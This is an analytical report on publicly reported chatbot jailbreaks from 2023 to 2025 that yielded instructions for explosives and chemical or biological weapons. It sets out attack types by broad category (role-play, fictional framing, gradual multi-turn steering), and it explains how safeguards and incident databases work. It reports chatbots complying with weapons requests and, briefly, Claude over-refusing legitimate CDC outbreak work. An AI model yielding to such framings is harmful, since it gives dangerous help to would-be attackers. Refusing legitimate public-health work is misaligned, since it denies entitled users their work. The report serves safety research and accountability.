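# Publicly reported chatbot jailbreaks that produced dangerous instructions, 2023 to 2025

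## What a chatbot jailbreak is and how cases become public

A chatbot jailbreak is an input that leads a chatbot to answer a request its maker trained or set it to refuse. The word comes from mobile phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. Between 2023 and 2025, users, security firms, reporters, government testers and AI companies published cases in which chatbots gave instructions for explosives, chemical or biological weapons and other hazards. In some of these cases a clever input defeated a working defence, but news coverage often also uses "jailbreak" for the others, in which the chatbot had little defence.

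### Why a chatbot can know something and decline to share it

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to write from an enormous body of text. That text includes chemistry textbooks, medical papers and histories of warfare, and the model learns much of what they contain. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research on safeguards, explains why it is hard for developers to remove the dangerous parts beforehand. The collections of text are so large that nobody can be sure every harmful passage is gone, and knowledge with a dangerous use often has a valuable one too. The review gives the example of coding skill, which helps both programmers and hackers.

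So companies mostly leave the knowledge in the model and try to change how it behaves. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In the most common version, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes it favour the kind they preferred. For a dangerous request, that is a refusal. The ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and it is difficult to specify the right behaviour precisely enough to cover everything people will ask.

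Safety training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, but the model keeps the underlying knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of tests by the government body, provides good evidence for this. The answers its testers extracted with jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. If training had erased the knowledge, the extracted answers should have been much worse.

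Refusal training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Companies therefore try to distinguish between acceptable and dangerous requests within a subject. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its approach in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Its models should refuse explicitly harmful requests, but for work with both good and bad uses, such as virology or genetic engineering, they should explain the general picture and leave out step-by-step detail. A screenshot of ChatGPT discussing a pathogen in general terms therefore doesn't show that its safeguards failed.

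### The layers around the model

A chatbot's safeguards are all the measures meant to stop harmful answers, including refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. A classifier is a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of a chatbot and blocks forbidden content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how several classifiers can run at once during a conversation, each watching for one type of violation. When one detects a problem, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions to steer its answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. OpenAI blocks biology answers that its filters flag as unsafe before they reach the user. Each block also triggers an automated review and, where necessary, a human one.

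Classifiers cost money to run, and strict ones block innocent users, which helps explain why they may cover some subjects and not others. Companies guard most heavily against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and within that group biology has had the most attention. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known product of this effort. The UK AI Security Institute found that systems were often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biological misuse.

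Monitoring is slower, and involves looking for patterns across many conversations and accounts rather than judging one message. Anthropic compares unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical use, and its staff also read hacker forums and social media. The last step is to ban accounts. OpenAI suspends accounts for misuse and says it may notify the police in egregious cases. Anthropic (2026) counted 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, but it can ban accounts for any breach of its terms, even use from an unsupported region, so the total doesn't show how many people asked about weapons.

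Companies also look for weaknesses themselves, through red teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. OpenAI says that in biology, people who are good at breaking models usually cannot judge whether the answer they get is dangerous, while biologists usually do not know how to break models, so the company pairs them up. A member of the public who posts a chatbot's bomb recipe has no such expert to check it. The post may still be useful to OpenAI, which watches social media as one way of finding new weaknesses, according to *Risky Business*, an article from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

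Bengio and colleagues compare layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers some of the holes in the one before. A classifier may still catch a jailbreak that gets past refusal training. But monitoring and bans often come after the user has the answer. Most public demonstrations end at that point, so they reveal little about whether the company would have noticed the account later.

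Some jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests, which makes it more serious because anyone trying to build a weapon would have many questions. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

### Bypassed, missing or never triggered

Strictly speaking, a jailbreak occurs when a chatbot refuses a plain request but answers after the user changes the input to bypass its safeguards. Careful testers document both the refusal and the answer.

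Missing safeguards are a separate issue from jailbreaks. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, outside its maker's control. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's refusals, that whoever runs it can switch off any additional monitoring, and that the maker cannot patch downloaded copies. It also warns that some ways of accessing a company's own models, such as interfaces without certain safeguard components, may introduce extra weaknesses. A dangerous answer from a model whose refusals have been removed shows what the model can produce, but it is poor evidence about a commercial chatbot's defences.

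Chatbots also sometimes answer harmful questions when every safeguard is on and the user has tried no trick. The UK AI Security Institute saw this happen even on subjects that companies had tried to protect. It may also have happened in a case that Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, relayed from the *Wall Street Journal*. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and bioweapons, and according to the headline, it answered. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. Pearl does not establish whether any of these users tried a jailbreak. If they just asked, the fault was a gap in the training or in the filters' coverage, and it would be misleading to say that attackers outwitted the system.

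The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* records an NBC News test of four OpenAI models under the same heading, "jailbroken", although two of them were open-weight models, which anyone can run without OpenAI's classifiers, monitoring or bans. The reporters' prompt may have worked on all four, but OpenAI could still change the defences on the two hosted models afterwards, which it could not do for downloaded copies of the others.

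Many tests report a compliance rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers. This rate is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it does not distinguish between the situations above. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or within a novice's reach. What matters for safety is uplift, or how much a chatbot improves a person's ability to do harm compared with other sources such as a web search. Researchers have measured uplift in very few public cases.

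### How a case reaches the public

Many cases become public when a user posts a screenshot on social media. Others come from security researchers, who sometimes publish within days of a product's launch. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, mentions researchers who said they had obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon from a new system one day after its release. Newsrooms run their own tests, and government institutes publish official findings. Court papers can reveal what a suspect typed, but only for people the police caught. Employees sometimes talk to reporters, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources included current and former staff of the major AI companies.

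Some of these routes are much more reliable than others. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) ranks court filings, official investigations and company disclosures highest as sources. It ranks first-hand social media posts last, but accepts them when they are the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate them. It tells editors to avoid screenshots whose origin can't be traced.

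Legal reporting requirements have added little to the public record so far. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed current and upcoming requirements. The European Union's AI Act makes certain companies report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of developers and catastrophic-scale events, and does not require publication either. The public record therefore depends on news coverage and volunteers, whose reports are collected in two public databases.

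| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Articles, papers, legal filings and posts that contributors submit | News articles from a tracking service |
| Who sorts cases and writes summaries | Human editors | Language models made by OpenAI |
| Name for harm that has not happened yet | Issue | Hazard |
| Fact-checking | Records allegations without ruling on every claim | No independent verification |
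| Size by mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |

Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read an article. The database's rules also fit jailbreaks badly. An incident must involve harm or near harm, and under the current guide, editors should normally leave out proof-of-concept security demonstrations and errors that stay inside a test. By that standard, the NBC News test seems to be an "issue" rather than an incident. The database nevertheless lists it as an incident, with public safety and the general public among the harmed parties. The entry is a year older than the current guide, which allows exceptions. Counts of the database's entries therefore mix safety tests with cases of actual harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for chatbots that encouraged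 self-harm, three of the twelve matches for 2025 were safety tests.

The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, is larger because it is automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. One OpenAI model removes the irrelevant AI stories, a bigger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards, and another writes the title and summary from up to three articles. Coverage that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a jailbreak that the press discusses for a month could appear several times.

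The summaries are labeled "AI generated", which is a reason to read them with caution. One example is the OECD's *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions*, about a chatbot that the messaging service Discord built with OpenAI's technology. The OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, such as injury or damage to property, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. According to the AI-generated reasoning for the Clyde entry, harm could follow if someone used the information maliciously, which is close to the definition of a hazard. But the reasoning then counts the spread of dangerous knowledge as actual harm and classifies the case as an incident. Entries like this are useful for finding the original articles, but they are weak evidence of anything the articles don't report.

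### What the public record leaves out

Failed jailbreak attempts are seldom published, because a refusal gives users and newspapers little to report. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, Atherton and McGregor say, an event usually does not count even as near harm if a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Readers can therefore use published cases to establish that a failure is possible, but not to estimate how often it happens.

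Famous products also get most of the scrutiny. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that databases miss unreported cases and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of US-registered filers except Alphabet, Google's parent. Some of that reflects how many people use ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues stress that a raw count combines how readily people report problems, how widely they use a system, and how often it does harm. A little-known chatbot may have a clean record because nobody has tested it.

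Real misuse is probably underrepresented in the public record, which leans towards demonstrations by people who meant no harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harmful event enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises the part AI played, keeps a record and passes it to a person who will report it. A shocking chatbot answer that goes viral easily meets these conditions. Terrorism cases often do not, because governments withhold details to protect national security. Companies also keep their own records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse records that developers do not share.

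Readers may be unable to check even a published case. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks and does not name the models in its main comparisons of safeguards. OpenAI also withholds details that could help people get around its defences. These precautions are sensible, but they mean readers have to trust the tester. Readers can be more confident when separate testers get similar results or when the company concerned confirms the problem.

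### Which cases count

The cases below became public between 2023 and 2025 and have an identifiable source: a named tester, a news organisation, a company, a public body or a court. In each, someone obtained or sought instructions for explosives, CBRN weapons or a comparable physical hazard. The report also covers cases where safeguards were missing or the user tried no trick, and distinguishes them from jailbreaks. It includes findings from 2026 where they change the understanding of an earlier case.

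This report describes methods only by broad type, such as role-play or gradual steering, as GAO also does, because people can reuse a jailbreak prompt once it is published. In the NBC News test, reporters used a prompt that someone else had already made public.

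## Cases disclosed by users, hackers and security firms

Individual users and hobbyists found the earlier cases below, and security companies found most of the later ones. A company can run thousands of attempts and count the failures, which a lone user seldom does, but it also usually has a commercial interest in the findings.

### Discord's Clyde, April 2023

Discord announced Clyde, an experimental chatbot, in March 2023. Users could use it in private messages, group messages or servers, according to Engadget's *Discord is already killing Clyde, its experimental OpenAI chatbot* (2023). By April, users had found that role-play could bypass its restrictions. Clyde gave instructions for napalm, methamphetamine and malware, according to the OECD's machine-written summary.

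Those subjects have little in common. A gap in Clyde's training on drug chemistry would not explain why it also helped with malicious software, so the role-play probably weakened its refusals in general. It may have been an early universal jailbreak, although three subjects are far too few to be sure.

Either OpenAI, which supplied the technology, or Discord, which built the product around it, could have prevented the answers. An outsider cannot tell from the answers alone whose safeguards should have caught them. Whenever one company puts another's model in its own product, this uncertainty makes it harder to know who should fix a failure.

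The OECD's entry contains no reply from Discord. In November 2023 the company announced on Clyde's support page that it would deactivate the chatbot at the end of the month. Without better evidence, the closure shouldn't count as a response to the jailbreak, because the notice came seven months later, Discord had called Clyde an experiment from the start, and the part of the notice that Engadget quotes gives no reason.

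The evidence in the Clyde case is typical of cases that start with users. A posted conversation can show that a chatbot gave a certain answer at least once, but a reader who repeats the test a month later may be using a different version of the product. Clyde is no longer available to test.

### Amadon and ChatGPT, September 2024

A hacker who uses the name Amadon got ChatGPT to give instructions for a homemade bomb by placing the conversation in a fictional setting. He took the story to the technology news site TechCrunch, and other outlets followed. GZERO, which covered the case in *An explosive ChatGPT hack*, also asked ChatGPT about its rules, and the chatbot replied that it was "strictly prohibited" from giving guidance on explosives. That reply does not prove how the chatbot behaves, but it fits OpenAI's stated policy and suggests that Amadon got around an existing safeguard, which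 makes this a jailbreak in the strict sense.

Amadon's evidence doesn't support his claim to TechCrunch that there was "no limit" to what a person could ask for after getting past the guardrails. A retired research scientist judged the bomb instructions largely accurate, according to NDTV's *Hacker Manipulates ChatGPT Into Revealing Instructions For Making Homemade Bomb*, but that doesn't show that the same approach would have worked for biological weapons, which companies guard against more heavily.

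Amadon's description of his work also suggests that published cases leave out failed attempts. NDTV quotes him comparing it to an "interactive puzzle", in which he learns what sets off ChatGPT's defences and what doesn't. Someone who works like this presumably gets many refusals. Readers can't tell from the coverage whether he needed two attempts, which would mean ChatGPT's safeguards were poor, or two hundred, which would mean they were at least an obstacle to less patient people.

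Amadon reported his finding through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which the company Bugcrowd operates. Bugcrowd told him to report it elsewhere, in line with the programme's rules. OpenAI explains that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asks people to report them on a separate form.

OpenAI has a point. Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting a few lines of code, then check that the attack no longer works. No particular line of code made ChatGPT accept Amadon's fiction. OpenAI could have blocked his exact wording, but the next person could have told a different story, and blocking all fiction would have made ChatGPT much less useful to novelists. So the redirection doesn't mean that OpenAI ignored him.

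OpenAI did not comment on TechCrunch's report, so outsiders could not tell whether it had changed anything. A normal bug report, by contrast, can end with the company announcing a fix and rewarding the finder. OpenAI has since opened a separate programme for AI-specific risks, which it describes in *Safety Bug Bounty*.

GZERO also said it was unclear whether a chatbot's maker would be legally liable for publishing such instructions. It considered copyrighted material and child sexual abuse material more likely to cause legal trouble.

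### Grok 3 and chemical weapons, February 2025

Shortly after Elon Musk's AI company xAI released its chatbot Grok 3 in February 2025, the developer Linus Ekenstam publicly demonstrated that it would produce detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. Several French technology sites reported this, one of them under a headline about hundreds of pages of instructions. The length is little evidence of danger, since a language model can write a wrong procedure at any length.

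xAI reacted quickly. OECD's *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy* includes a machine-written summary of an article from 28 February, and by then the company had already added some safeguards. According to the same summary, Grok could still provide this kind of information afterwards. Another summary in the entry describes xAI's response as partial.

The summaries suggest that Grok had few safeguards for Ekenstam to get past. One attributes the problem to a release "without sufficient safeguards", and none describes a trick. The speed of the fix also supports this explanation. Training a large model to refuse a new class of requests, and checking that it can still help with legitimate chemistry, normally takes longer than adding a filter or a standing instruction. If xAI could add something within days, it could probably have added it before the release. A record of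 the original Grok 3 refusing a plain request would be good evidence against this reading.

The case is mainly evidence about how xAI prepared the release. It is much weaker evidence that chatbots are hard to defend, because breaking a minimal defence doesn't show how well a stronger one would hold.

The OECD's entry combines eight articles. Four are about chemical weapons, three are about claims that Grok was suppressing criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and one is about Musk's suggestion that people upload their medical documents to Grok. A language model used by the OECD's monitor classified the whole entry as an incident, and its main explanation covers only the alleged censorship. The classification therefore doesn't support counting the entry as a weapons incident.

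### The first days of GPT-5, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, having trained it with a new method called safe-completion. This method teaches a model to give as much help as it safely can instead of simply declining, as it would under refusal training. Within a day, at least three security companies announced that they had jailbroken GPT-5, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*.

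NeuralTrust and Tenable both built up to their request gradually over a conversation, and NeuralTrust also used storytelling. NeuralTrust obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages and Tenable after four. A third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and published scores.

NeuralTrust and Tenable used similar methods and got much the same result, so there is little reason to doubt that GPT-5 would give such instructions to a user who led up to them gradually. SC Media describes the results as instructions for explosive devices, but a Molotov cocktail is a crude incendiary weapon that rioters have used for generations. OpenAI's filters on biology answers would not have applied. The two reports therefore show a weakness in GPT-5's ordinary refusals but provide almost no evidence about its protections against weapons that could kill thousands.

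OpenAI's own tests gave reason to expect that GPT-5 would be about as easy to jailbreak as its predecessors. It handled malicious prompts better than o3, an earlier model with refusal training, but did about as well as o3 and the older GPT-4o on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks. Much of the surprise in the coverage came from the idea that a new safety method should have prevented such jailbreaks.

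An OpenAI spokesperson said that testers inside and outside the company had spent about 5,000 hours on red teaming. Users would match that total if 5,000 of them tried for an hour each, and a new version of ChatGPT attracts far more people than that. Some of them will find a jailbreak, so finding one within a day is less embarrassing for OpenAI than it looks.

Of the three sets of figures, only SPLX's come with a total number of attempts. SPLX tested GPT-5 first without a system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, and then with a basic one that covered safety. The safety score rose from 13.6% to 57.1%, the security score from 2.4% to 43.4%, and the "business alignment" score from 1.7% to 43%. Because the system prompt made such a large difference, the lowest scores are a poor guide to ChatGPT as the public uses it. They are more relevant to software developers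 who build on the model without adding their own instructions. The scores also cover broad categories, so a safety score of 13.6% does not mean that GPT-5 gave bomb-making instructions the other 86.4% of the time.

OpenAI told SC Media that it takes steps to reduce malicious use and is "continually improving safeguards" against jailbreaks. In this general statement, the company neither disputed the findings nor announced a fix for any of them.

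As with Clyde, the OECD's monitor recorded NeuralTrust's result as an incident, in *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety*, although the only people known to have received these instructions were researchers who were trying to get them.

### What security firms have to gain

NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX all sell security products or services, so they had good reason to publish quickly. Reporters cover the launch of a famous model, and a firm that jailbreaks it on the first day gets its name into the same articles. A manager who reads that GPT-5's built-in safeguards failed within hours is also more likely to pay for extra ones.

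Even so, the firms had good reason not to invent jailbreaks, because OpenAI can check published ones and the firms' business depends on their technical reputation.

Selection is the bigger concern. A firm chooses which model to test, which requests to make, what counts as a success and whether to publish. A team that tried and failed to jailbreak GPT-5, for example, would have had little reason to publish.

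Security firms say that determined users can jailbreak current chatbots, and the UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, reached the same conclusion from its own tests. The firms' commercial interest matters more for their percentages and rankings, which depend on choices that outsiders often can't examine.

### Cisco's tests, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Cisco, an American maker of networking equipment that also sells AI security software, reported on its tests of eight open-weight models. The developers included DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Google, Alibaba and Microsoft, according to Euronews' *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed* (2025). Across 499 conversations, the testers spread their jailbreak attempts over several messages.

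These attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages, and 92.78% of the time against Mistral's Large-2. The models tested were open-weight, so the results are weak evidence about DeepSeek's own app or any other hosted service with additional filters.

On 27 May 2026 Cisco published a similar test of 15 closed models, which only their makers control. It sent each model 2,006 single messages and held 1,456 longer conversations in total, an average of about 97 per model. Cisco reports the share of attacks that succeeded, a form of compliance rate.

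| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | about 34% | 88.30% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looked far safer than Nova 2 Lite when tested with single messages, but less safe when tested over several messages. This supports Cisco's main argument that single-message tests can't replace tests with longer conversations. It also means that longer conversations were not always the more effective attack.

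When the testers switched on Grok's reasoning, so that it worked through a problem before answering, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. Two people who think they are using the same model may therefore have quite different protection, depending on its settings.

None of these figures measures how often chatbots gave weapons instructions. Cisco's test covered many kinds of forbidden content. Failures in the single-message part were concentrated in hate speech, specialised advice and profanity, which is a nuisance for a business using a chatbot in customer service but not a security threat.

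Cisco also found that the gap between single messages and longer conversations tended to be wider for companies whose public statements emphasise capability than for those that emphasise safety. This finding is only suggestive, because the test covered just five companies and deciding what a company emphasises takes a good deal of judgement.

The researchers conclude that protection has to move outside the model, to measures such as filters and monitoring. They add that their findings can inform products such as Cisco AI Defense. The advice is sensible, since layered safeguards are standard practice at the big AI companies, but it also promotes what Cisco sells. None of the five AI companies immediately answered Cybersecurity Dive's request for comment.

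In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported a Cisco test that bears more directly on weapons. Constantin (2026) relayed in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that the researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages and elicited information about biological weapons through gradual steering. If the answers were specific, this is a more serious finding than the petrol bomb case of August 2025, because companies say they guard biology most carefully. But "information about biological weapons" can mean anything from the history of a Soviet programme to a laboratory procedure, and OpenAI's policy allows general explanations.

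The headline of Constantin's article also gives a success rate of 88%, which readers will take as the rate for bioweapon questions. The figure almost certainly comes from the May report, which gives 88.30% as Grok's result across all kinds of forbidden content. Grok was not one of the three chatbots named in the bioweapon test, and every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored lower than Grok in the May report.

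Constantin also reports a case of over-refusal, in which Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### Mindgard and Kimi, 2026

In July 2026, Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke two models from the Chinese company Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. The BBC reported the findings in September. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), an article by the news site bdnews24, summarises the BBC's report.

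Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would then "freely offer up recommendations" on other harmful topics. If so, an inexperienced user might not need to know what to ask next. Mindgard also believed that attackers could use a compromised K2.6 to run code on the computers behind it and connect to the internet. That would be a more conventional security flaw, which Moonshot could fix without changing how the model answers questions.

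Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again a week later. It published a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked it for comment. Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was in discussion with Mindgard. It also began an internal review, which Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* also reported.

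Ekenstam's public demonstration with Grok 3 led to new safeguards within days, while Mindgard's private emails apparently went unanswered for weeks. These cases suggest why a researcher might go to the press early, though they are too few to establish a rule. Publicity can also alert people who want to misuse the weakness.

Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This may well be true and doesn't contradict Mindgard's finding, because a model can refuse 99 out of 100 dangerous requests and still answer the one an attacker has carefully prepared. To compare the two accounts, an outsider would need to know whether Moonshot's tests included jailbreaks and how many attempts Mindgard made before it succeeded.

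Whatever the review concludes, Moonshot can repair only the service it runs itself, because Kimi is an open-weight model.

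## Tests by newsrooms and campaign groups

Journalists don't sell security software, so they lack the commercial motive that makes security firms' figures harder to judge. But they do want a striking story, and campaign groups want technology companies to change their practices. Newsrooms usually ask the company for a reply before they publish, which gives readers a second account to compare.

### NBC News and ChatGPT, October 2025

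The most detailed press test of 2025 is NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025). NBC published it on or just before 10 October, when Abdullahi (2025) summarised it in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*.

The reporters used a single jailbreak prompt with many different forbidden requests. Four OpenAI models gave them hundreds of answers, including instructions for homemade explosives, napalm, chemical agents and a nuclear bomb. GPT-5, then the main model in ChatGPT, refused every time.

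| Model | How people could use it in October 2025 | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free download (open-weight) | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93%, number of tests not published |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after reaching a usage limit | 49%, number of tests not published |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT, as the main model | 0 of 20 |

The same prompt worked for explosives, poisons and nuclear weapons, so it was a universal jailbreak for at least some of these models. It failed about half the time on GPT-5-mini, but that is a modest obstacle because a user can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 49% chance of success, a person who tried three times would get at least one answer about 87% of the time.

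The percentages cover requests about weapons and other subjects, such as defrauding a bank, and NBC News doesn't break them down by subject. Companies guard CBRN subjects more heavily than fraud, so the rate for weapons questions alone may have been lower. The answers also varied in quality, and a biosecurity researcher who reviewed ten of them doubted they would work as complete instructions.

The figure for the open-weight models is the most reliable. With 250 tests, the true rate is probably between 94% and 99%, provided the requests were typical of what the reporters wanted to measure. Readers can't calculate a similar range for o4-mini or GPT-5-mini without knowing the number of tests, because 49% could come from 35 tests or 350.

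NBC News also doesn't say whether its reporters used the hosted models through the ChatGPT app or OpenAI's developer interface. This could matter because the UK AI Security Institute has warned that some interfaces lack certain safeguards.

### Why ChatGPT's fallback mattered

In October 2025, ChatGPT switched users from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a faster and cheaper version, once they had sent a certain number of messages. According to NBC News, the limit was 10 messages every five hours for free users and 160 every three hours for Plus subscribers.

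A free user could therefore reach the weaker model within minutes, without technical skill and perhaps without noticing. A Plus subscriber would have had to send almost one message a minute for three hours to reach it. Free users, about whom OpenAI presumably knew least, were thus the most likely to get the model on which the jailbreak worked half the time.

The fallback was a sensible way to save money, and most people who reached it wanted help with homework or emails, but it made GPT-5's perfect score a poor guide to the safety of ChatGPT as a whole. An attacker needs only one weak model, and ChatGPT also still offered o4-mini, which answered 93% of the harmful requests. Cisco later found a similar problem within a single model, Grok, whose resistance to jailbreaks varied greatly with its reasoning setting.

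GPT-5-mini belonged to the same generation as GPT-5, so age is unlikely to explain the difference between them. OpenAI might have trained the small model less thoroughly, or small models might be worse at recognising tricks, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

### How much twenty refusals can prove

GPT-5 refused all 20 harmful requests, but this doesn't mean it would have refused the next 1,000. If it would answer a share *p* of such requests, the chance that it refuses 20 in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰.

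If *p* were 5%, the chance of getting only refusals would be about 36%, so that result would be unremarkable. If *p* were 10%, the chance would be about 12%. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 13.9%, so at 95% confidence NBC News' result is compatible with any true rate up to about 14%. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, the reporters would have needed about 300 refusals in a row.

This calculation assumes that the 20 tests were independent. If the reporters asked a few questions several times each, the tests provide less information than 20 different questions would, and the true rate could be even higher.

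Even so, 20 tests are enough to show that GPT-5 resisted this prompt better than GPT-5-mini did. If GPT-5 had been as easy to fool, the chance of it refusing all 20 times would have been about 1 in 700,000. The sample is too small to show precisely how resistant GPT-5 was.

NBC News also tried the jailbreak on the newest versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama. The reporters asked each model for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all four refused. NBC News doesn't say how many questions the reporters asked, so nobody can calculate an upper limit on how often the jailbreak would work on these models.

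The comparison between companies is also unfair, because jailbreaks often work better on one company's models than another's, and the reporters built their investigation around a prompt that worked on OpenAI's. A fair ranking would need an equally determined search for prompts that work on Claude or Gemini. Later tests suggest that such searches succeed. Cisco got information about biological weapons from Claude and Gemini in 2026. Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that same year.

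### OpenAI's reply

In August 2025 OpenAI invited outsiders to submit vulnerabilities, and NBC News then sent the company the findings. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that asking its chatbots for help with mass harm violates its usage policies and that users who repeatedly ask such questions might be banned. The spokesperson added that OpenAI constantly refines its models and regularly holds events like the vulnerability challenges.

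OpenAI did not dispute the results or announce a fix. NBC News kept the prompt secret because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several of the tested models. OpenAI hosts two of those tested, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and could have changed them, but it didn't explain in its reply why the prompt still worked on them.

OpenAI had said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release in April 2025, but this weakness evidently remained. Sarah Meyers West of AI Now, a group that campaigns for responsible AI, saw the results as a reason for outside scrutiny and told NBC News that companies "can't be left to do their own homework". The results support her argument better if an independent tester would probably have caught the jailbreak before release. That may well be true, since the prompt was so simple, but readers can't judge without seeing it.

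OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also pointed to their other safeguards, which can include alerting an employee or the police about a user who seems intent on harm. xAI did not respond. NBC News doesn't mention any warning or ban during its tests. That is weak evidence that OpenAI's monitoring failed, because NBC did much of its testing on open-weight models, which OpenAI doesn't monitor.

### CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, late 2025

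NBC News used a trick to get answers to obviously dangerous questions. In November and December 2025, testers for CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, instead gave the chatbot good reason to suspect the person asking, then asked questions that would often be harmless on their own.

When the study came out in March 2026, Chopra reported for the news agency AFP in *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* that the testers had posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They tried ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The scenarios included school shootings, stabbings, political assassinations and bombings of religious sites.

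In each conversation, the testers first asked two questions suggesting that the user had violence in mind, then made two requests for practical help, according to the technology site Gizmodo. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the clues included racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and language used by "incels", an online subculture of men who resent women. The testers ran each combination twice and collected 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot.

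The testers sorted the answers into three categories, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site. "Assisted" meant the chatbot gave actionable information that could support violence, "refused" meant it declined to help, and "not actionable" meant the answer had no useful or harmful detail. This scheme is better than just counting refusals, because a vague answer doesn't help anyone, but it depends on the testers' judgement of what counts as actionable.

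For the American accounts, the chatbots assisted 76% of the time and refused 20% of the time. The differences between products were large:

| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of answers |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Each assisted in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Refused in 49 of 72 answers (68%) |

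The results for Perplexity and Meta AI differ by about two answers out of 72 each, which is too few to rank one above the other. The difference between Claude and Perplexity is far too large to be due to chance.

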